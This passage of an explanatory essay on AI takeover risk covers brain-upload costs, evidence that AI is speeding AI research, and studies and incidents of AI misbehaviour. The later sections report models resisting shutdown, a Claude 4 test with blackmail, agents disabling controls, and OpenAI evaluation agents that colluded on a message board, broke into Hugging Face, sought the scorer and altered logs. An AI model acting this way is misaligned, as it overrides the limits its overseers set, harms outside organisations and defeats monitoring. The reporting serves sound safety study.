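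A scan also captures only one moment. To form new memories, an upload needs the rules by which its synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear. These rules are hard to learn because the methods that show individual synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to watch the same synapse over several days. Binder thinks slightly wrong rules would affect a person in something like the way long-term drug use does, leaving them recognisable but changing how they learn, feel and behave. An AI that uploaded everyone without caring much about accuracy could change them all in this way.

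An AI could also produce a convincing imitation without scanning anybody. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the author, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. They call this a simulation, because it copies the output without the brain process that produced it.

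### One brain, then eight billion

Binder estimates that even a superintelligence would need at least six months to produce the first human emulation, and more realistically over a year. It would have to work out the rules for synapses and test the whole process on mice before scanning a person. The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 improved microscopes and one to two thousand workers. These figures are rough, and Binder says that Claude wrote most of the appendices behind them.

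He doubts that a superintelligence would find a fundamentally better method, since any method has to extract petabytes of information from tissue dense with detail 15 nanometres across. But he says he hasn't tried hard to think of one, and mentions nanobots as a possibility he hasn't examined. If Drexler's assemblers are possible, scanning could be far faster than he estimates.

Without them, uploading everyone would be an enormous industrial project. At 16,000 microscope-years per brain, scanning eight billion people in ten years would take about 13 trillion microscopes, or 1,600 per person. Forcibly uploading all of humanity therefore needs an industrial explosion, just as using people for material does. An AI could act faster by preserving everyone's brain first and scanning the brains later, but this would kill everyone long before it had uploaded more than a few people.

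### The energy cost of an upload

An AI might upload people to save resources, but only if an upload uses less than a person does. The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, or about 2,400 watts per person, including all industry and transport. An emulation is cheaper if

computing needed ÷ efficiency of the computer < 2,400 watts

where computing is in operations per second and efficiency is in operations per joule. AI Impacts (2015) lists Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the three levels of detail that their workshop thought most plausible: 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second. For current chips, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a server with eight processors that performs about 3 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second on 12,000 watts. That is 2.5 × 10¹² operations per joule.

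| What the emulation models | Operations per second | Efficiency needed, per joule | Power on current chips | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 400 kilowatts | 170 times |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 gigawatts | 1.7 million times |
| Each neuron's chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 terawatts | 1.7 billion times |

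On current chips, even the simplest upload would use as much energy as about 170 people, and the most detailed would use a fifth of the world's energy supply. If chips became twice as efficient every two years, the simplest upload would use only one person's share after about 15 years. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, reports that the workshop leaned towards the middle level of detail. Newer estimates for that kind of model are lower. For example, Binder uses 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second for neurons with five electrical compartments each, about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure.

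The table overstates how well current chips would run brain simulations, because the simulations can't use the parts of the processor that reach those speeds. They also need to keep several petabytes in memory. Binder concludes that one emulation running at normal speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors. At about 1,500 watts per processor, including the rest of the server, the emulation would draw 15 to 60 megawatts, the energy share of 6,000 to 25,000 people. He calculates that all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could emulate about 2,000 people.

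The laws of physics require an ordinary computer at room temperature to use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules each time it erases a bit of information. At 10²⁵ operations per second, 2,400 watts provides less than a tenth of that energy per operation. An upload simulated in that much detail could use less energy than a person does now only if it ran on a reversible computer, which avoids erasing information. Nobody has built one at a useful scale.

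A brain does the same job on about 20 watts, so hardware far better than today's is clearly possible. But 2,400 watts is easy to beat, because it includes cars, steelworks and air conditioning. An AI that kept people alive on as little power as possible could start from the 100 watts a body uses and add the power needed to grow food.

Running an upload slowly saves energy too. At the simplest level of detail, current chips could run a person on 2,400 watts at about a 170th of normal speed, so one day of the upload's life would take nearly six months. A stored scan that nobody runs needs almost no power.

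## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Robots and brain scanners would take years to build, but AI research needs little more than people and computers. Runaway self-improvement, the first step in the claim, could therefore be well under way before an AI could do much to the physical world. Until late 2026, nearly all the figures on how much AI speeds up AI research came from the companies that build the models, and outsiders had few ways to check them.

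The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and benchmark results, including results for unreleased models. They also conducted about 15 interviews. METR accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

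### A doubling at Anthropic

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or another AI can grade. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with it, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

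The main evidence METR could publish is a benchmark index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks AI accounts for most of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other causes probably mattered a lot when it began in late 2025. If AI accounts for two-thirds of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has made progress 1.6 times as fast on its own, or almost twice as fast if it accounts for nearly all of the rise.

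METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms or compute, which is the limiting factor in some of the mathematical models. It found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident, because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

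Outsiders can't check most of these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

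That is a reasonable motive, but it leaves the public case weakest on the most important point here, whether AI caused the rise in scores. Almost none of the reasons for attributing the rise to AI are public, although the rise itself has a published number and interval.

### How the index works

The index is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's version combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Few models have taken all the same tests, so Epoch estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In simplified form, it assumes that

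expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose s is 0.2. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets half the marks. A model 10 points better gets 88%, and one 20 points better gets 98%. A test that models have nearly solved therefore can't distinguish between the best of them, and the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

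The best public models have recently gained roughly 14 points a year on the index. At the 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency given earlier, that corresponds to about a ninefold gain in efficiency each year. A rise of 28 points a year would correspond to a 75-fold gain, because doubling the yearly rise squares the yearly multiple. Doubling the yearly rise is therefore more impressive than it sounds, though, as with chess ratings, the result depends on the choice of scale.

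### What could change the estimate

The estimate depends on which models the analysis includes. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, with no change of pace before or after. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which included fewer unreleased models, was about 1.7.

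A company's own trend can also steepen because the company has overtaken its rivals. Suppose the best rival model improves by 15 points a year. A company that starts the year 8 points behind that model and ends it 5 points ahead has gained 28 points, almost twice the rival's gain, although the field as a whole has not sped up. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster by comparison.

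With all developers included, the public record looks much steadier. In Epoch's figures, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year against a trend of 14 or 15. If Anthropic's unreleased models had always been a fixed number of months ahead of the public ones, both lines would have the same slope. If both results are right, either Anthropic has gained on the rest of the field or the gap between what companies have and what they release has grown.

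The choice of tests also affects the result. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may train its models more heavily towards its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. METR adds that the gains may be smaller on messy work that can't be graded automatically. It also says 1.9 could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice.

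A change of this size has happened before, with another cause. Epoch found that the best scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. At that time AI wrote only a small fraction of the code at Anthropic, so a near-doubling in the rate of improvement on the index does not by itself show that AI is doing the research. METR's attribution therefore depends on its other evidence, most of which is redacted.

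### What the companies report

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that each engineer was producing eight times as much code as before. Anthropic also described a test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Tom's Hardware also points out that nobody has audited the figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to sell shares to the public.

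More code does not necessarily mean more progress. Engineers who can get a program by asking for it will request test scripts and charts that they would not have spent an afternoon writing themselves. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. It also found that Claude still falls well short at choosing which goals to pursue, work that Anthropic usually gives to its most senior people.

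Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, includes a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that progress be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

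In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), putting its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the twofold threshold.

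Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Its own models made these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic found no sustained doubling then, and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5. By early November it was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

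In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim is about what its systems can do rather than how fast OpenAI is progressing. People still choose the research priorities, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed someone to step in. The system could still save a lot of time, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include enough information to estimate how much. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

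### Asking people how much faster they work

In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff about Mythos Preview, and the median answer was that it multiplied their output by four. Cunningham and colleagues used that figure to test whether progress was sustaining itself. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the real number was a little lower. By October, staff using the best internal model were reporting an average gain of about 12 times, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that these later figures come from interviews and informal Slack polls.

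People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced programmers work on software they knew well and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed that it was making them faster.

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how much today's models help. METR has since collected newer data, which it discusses in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the programmers were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and concluded that it was of little use for judging the level of risk.

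The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict definition of a fourfold gain, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have its staff work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55 overall, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. A programmer who produces four times as many experiments with AI might truthfully answer "four" and still fall far short of the strict definition.

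The figures so far measure different things:

| When (2026) | Source | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Survey of 130 Anthropic staff | Their own output | 4 times |
| After the March survey | Redwood Research | Speed of all staff work | 1.55 times |
| August | Anthropic, publicly | Speed of research | Less than 2 times |
| September | Anthropic, with Opus 5.5 | Overall speed-up | At least 1.5 times |
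| October | Polls and interviews of Anthropic staff | Their own productivity | About 12 times |
| October | METR | Progress on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress can both be true. Cotra's explanation starts from the fact that software is only part of what makes models better. Suppose software and training compute each contributed one unit of progress a year. For total progress to double to four units while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so software research must go three times as fast. If software had contributed twice as much as compute, software research would have to go 2.5 times as fast.

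Software research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally (the earlier case of an elasticity of 1) and compute grows no faster than before, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

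Ten is close to the twelve that staff report, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. I would give it little weight, because almost any answer from the staff would have fallen within the range this arithmetic can produce. Before the final adjustment, it turns METR's low figure of 1.3 into a labour gain of two to three times, and its high figure of 3 into a gain of 16 to 25 times.

The calculation is more useful for testing sceptical guesses. Under the square-root rule, Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 implies that software research would speed up by only about 25%, and overall progress by less. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, but its lower figure of 1.3 matches the top of it.

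### Which doubts have weakened

Some doubts about acceleration are based on older models or a shorter record. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos Preview was just a bigger model trained with more compute than the trend would predict, in which case later models would fall back to a slower pace. METR found that training compute did not grow unusually fast and that the later internal models continued the rise, which is strong evidence against this explanation.

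A sceptical paper from December 2025 found no empirical confirmation of an intelligence explosion. That is still correct if an explosion means progress that keeps accelerating by itself. But the paper no longer supports the broader claim that AI has had no visible effect on the pace of AI research, because METR's evidence is nearly a year newer and comes from inside a company.

The evidence from Epoch's steady trend in public models has weakened less. The trend doesn't show an acceleration at Anthropic, possibly because it excludes unreleased models, but it is still the best evidence that the whole field had not doubled its pace by September 2026. METR's assessment covers only one company, and nobody has had comparable access to OpenAI or Google.

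Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on a set of real research tasks from inside the company, while their scores on other tests kept rising. METR's finding doesn't address this, because it applies to tasks with clear specifications and Naam's argument is about work closer to actual research. If he is right, models may be improving much faster at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones to run. McCandlish says METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

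Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. This is sometimes offered as a sign that the whole industry is speeding up, but OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The combined growth rate therefore rose as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, even if neither company's own growth sped up.

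### Faster work or a loop that sustains itself

Suppose AI made every researcher twice as fast and then never improved again. Progress would jump, but ideas would get harder to find at a faster rate too, and the pace would drift back towards the old one. A doubled pace can last only if something keeps growing faster than before. If staff and compute don't, it has to be AI's contribution. This is why Cotra treats a sustained doubling as a much bigger event than a single gain in productivity. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. (A later section covers how other forecasters, including Christiano, responded.)

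Even a lasting doubling doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing, which is the test of a self-sustaining loop described earlier. Anthropic's staff and compute are both still growing, and some of the progress comes from that growth.

The self-reports allow a rough check against Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15% more research productivity per index point, which assumes that r is 1. Staff said their gain had doubled from about 6 times to 12 times over roughly four months. If Anthropic's score was rising by about 28 points a year, it rose around nine points in that time, so the gain grew by 8% per point. Even if the staff's estimates are accurate, this is only about half of what the loop requires, and close to the 9% found for earlier models. But if r is near the top of its estimated range, 7% would be enough. I also assumed the 28-point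 rate, so the check can't settle whether the gain is large enough.

A year of benchmark scores can't settle whether progress is still accelerating either. Suppose a company gained 15 points one year and 28 the next. In the second year, it might have gained 7 points every quarter, a faster but steady pace, or it might have gained 5, 6.2, 7.6 and 9.2 points, still accelerating at the end. The two paths never differ by more than three points during that year, so modest errors in the scores of a few models could hide the difference. They would separate clearly the following year, when the steady pace would add another 28 points and the accelerating one more than 50 if quarterly gains kept growing by the same proportion.

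An experiment could give an answer sooner. A company could randomly assign its research teams to use either its newest model or an older one, with equal staff and compute. It would then count only improvements that hold up in full-size training runs, not lines of code or researchers' impressions of their own speed. The difference between the teams would show how much a given rise in capability speeds up research. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether that effect was growing, and combining the results with an estimate of r would show how close the loop was to sustaining itself. However, half the teams would have to use the older model for several months, which a company racing its competitors would want to avoid.

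## How AI systems behave in tests and in real incidents

Faster AI research threatens human control only if the resulting systems escape correction or pursue goals that nobody gave them. Researchers have tested models for both kinds of behaviour, mostly in artificial settings. But in July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into another company's computers without being asked.

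### Switching a model off

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

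The philosopher Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doubts that these results show much about dangerous situations. The researchers had asked the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt the job. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only after they wrote that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

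Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance to shutdown in three models by explaining that they could comply by asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that the operators could wipe them and install something more capable. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder then, so the models were probably just trying to finish the maths.

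Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the shutdown, and that a single study of one task cannot support broad conclusions. He is right that evidence of a survival instinct is missing, but the motive may matter less for human control than he suggests. A system that ignores a shutdown command to finish a task is still running, and an operator in an emergency may not have time to try several wordings.

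Thorstad also discusses an Anthropic test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The plot is so contrived that the model may have been playing the role that seemed to fit the story.

### Tempting shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to avoid unclear instructions and dramatic plots. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one job, a cost-control system is about to stop a machine-learning run, and the model can either save the results and request an extension or disable the control. In another, the model can handle a budget shortfall through the proper channels or take credits from another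 team without approval.

The researchers wrote eight versions of each job and ran every version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). These figures include the quarter of runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

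Whether the model could finish the job honestly mattered most, and telling it that success was critical made little difference. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes similar behaviour in chess, where some models playing against Stockfish occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially after researchers told them they could not win by normal play.

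This is weaker than the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since most models usually followed the rules. But the tasks were short and dull, and cheating offered little benefit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that a model can take a forbidden shortcut without planning anything against human interests.

### Putting a goal above people

*ManagerBench* (2025) tests a different part of the third step by making models choose between an operational goal and human safety. In a matching set of cases, the harm falls only on objects, which lets the researchers identify models that are merely overcautious. Many models consistently chose the harmful option to advance their goal. When the researchers asked them directly how harmful the options were, their answers agreed with human judgements, which fits Bostrom's argument that understanding people doesn't guarantee caring about them.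 The choices were hypothetical, however, and nobody knows how well they predict what a model would do to real people.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the results of these tests. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), two simulated agents run short of energy and can attack each other to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but only in 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. The four other models in the comparison never attacked. Those percentages match five trials out of six and one out of six, so the sample was probably tiny. The default prompt in *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tells each agent that its primary goal is to survive. An experiment like this can show what a model does with a survival goal, but not that models develop one by themselves.

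In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They called loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was weakest on whether results from artificial settings carry over to real use, where no study did well. The only two studies of whether an AI could copy itself without help pointed in opposite directions. Uuk and colleagues suspect that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically, because a responsible researcher would not take the risk.

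### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI unintentionally took a risk of this kind while running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software by using one particular weakness. To measure the agents' full ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

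About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

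On 11 July, the attacking agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven hours after they first read files there. By early the next morning they had spread to more of the company's systems, and they eventually downloaded four private collections of code.

People were much slower, as a timeline drawn from the accounts of OpenAI and METR shows.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
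|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The shared system failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI replaced the system, fixed the known flaws and restarted the evaluations |
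| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder it had not identified | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI found further versions of the research model | OpenAI shut them down |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack, and about eight weeks from the first warning sign, to connect the attack with its own agents. On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Axios stresses in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs.

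It is also unclear how much people did to end the attack. Most of the agents, including all the leading coordinators that METR identified, stopped running early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs but doesn't know what.

### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for new participants. Ninety-seven were looking for information about the program that would score their work, or access to it. Eighty-nine were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions.

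Many of these agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. *Instrumental Choices* shows the same pattern on a far smaller scale.

The attack was also pointless. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the answers they were supposed to obtain by hacking. They didn't submit them because they believed, from their reading of a research paper, that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers found by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents attacked a company for clues about how to fool this scorer, but as METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

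The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another avoided actions that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher because it considered this social engineering. METR found between three and six agents that considered reporting the activity to a person, but none did.

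Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help the others. Researchers use shutdown tests to check whether a system protects itself, and these agents did nearly the opposite. Self-preservation is useful to an agent that has to finish the work itself, but much less useful when hundreds of others can continue it. Threatening to end individual runs would therefore do little to control such a group.

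At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small test alterations. The target was nearly always a scorer that the agents imagined. The agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people, though they often discussed getting past automated security checks. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of this material. METR saw no sign that the model had lied about the material, but could not rule this out.

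OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. It found cases in which a model had cheated, been rewarded, and so become more likely to cheat again. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the computer system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Nobody at OpenAI had intended this, which makes it a clear example of misalignment. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

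### Other cases

Developers other than OpenAI have had this problem too. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, the earliest in April. METR also cites an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

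The institute later tested GPT-6 Astra before its September release, in a fully simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this result doesn't support the hope that greater capability alone will keep newer models within bounds.

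### Early takeover or bad testing?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The case for taking it this seriously is that the agents had a trivial goal and still sought passwords, control of other computers and allies, much as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board quickly joined the attack.

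Others see a familiar kind of security failure. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in monitoring and governance. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it explored what it could do. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other models. In OpenAI's early experiments, using the instructions and software from its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same evaluation.

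Both readings are partly right. Stopping the run on 27 June or using a more secure test environment would probably have prevented the attack. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them carried on after noting that Hugging Face was off limits. If insecure test environments were the only problem, incidents should become rare once companies fix them, and people can check whether that happens.

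The motives METR found mostly concerned passing the evaluation or helping other agents pass it. None resembled a wish to rule, which counts against interpreting the attack as an attempted takeover. No lives depended on what the agents did, so we can't tell from the attack whether they would have killed people to succeed. But they knew their actions were wrong by human standards and usually continued for the sake of a test score.

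There was no runaway gain in ability either. By pooling their work, the agents achieved things that METR doubts a single agent could have, but the underlying models didn't improve. In the days METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

The incident is close to the reverse of a treacherous turn, because these systems misbehaved while they were still weak and wrote down their reasons as they acted. That gave people a warning and plenty to study. The incident also showed that a group of agents can act far outside its instructions for days before the company running it understands what is happening. This is the part of the second step that the incident supports best.

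### Whether people can still stop them

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it switched the agents off without much difficulty. Early on 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The agents had also offered little resistance on 13 July. After Hugging Face cancelled their access, one that was still running assumed that the service was overloaded and wrote that it would wait.

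Longer pauses followed at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week halt to some of the training for models it planned to release, and a hold on its largest planned training run that lasted until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

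The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions again and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September had announced a pause in all other training and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

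The September incident suggests that better security had not solved the problem, though people apparently reacted within days this time instead of weeks. The pauses are good evidence that developers can stop systems running on their own computers, at least when they know something is wrong and are willing to lose time. They are weaker evidence that developers could stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere, or one that many other organisations depend on.

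Both the delay and the pause would have worse consequences if AI research sped up. If it ran ten times as fast, the nine days OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents would be enough time for about three months of progress at the present rate. A four-month lead, roughly what the best closed models have over open ones, would shrink to about 12 days, so a two-week pause would be enough to lose it.

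Companies already consider their rivals when deciding whether to pause development. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic may still stop some work voluntarily, as it did in the summer, but those pauses affected only part of its research and lasted only weeks.

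On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

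There has been less agreement on the pace of AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

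The evidence since October shows little sign of a slowdown. In November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might soon cross its threshold for accelerated research, which is evidence against one. METR's October estimate can't show whether the pace changed in mid-September, because it compared periods of a year or more and would barely reflect such a recent change.

Outside evaluators could shorten the time between a warning and a decision to stop, but only if they have the authority to halt a run or can quickly reach someone who does. On 27 June, OpenAI's own responders received the alert, traced it to the right agents, and let them continue, so more observers would not have been enough to stop them.

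## Expert forecasts and written scenarios

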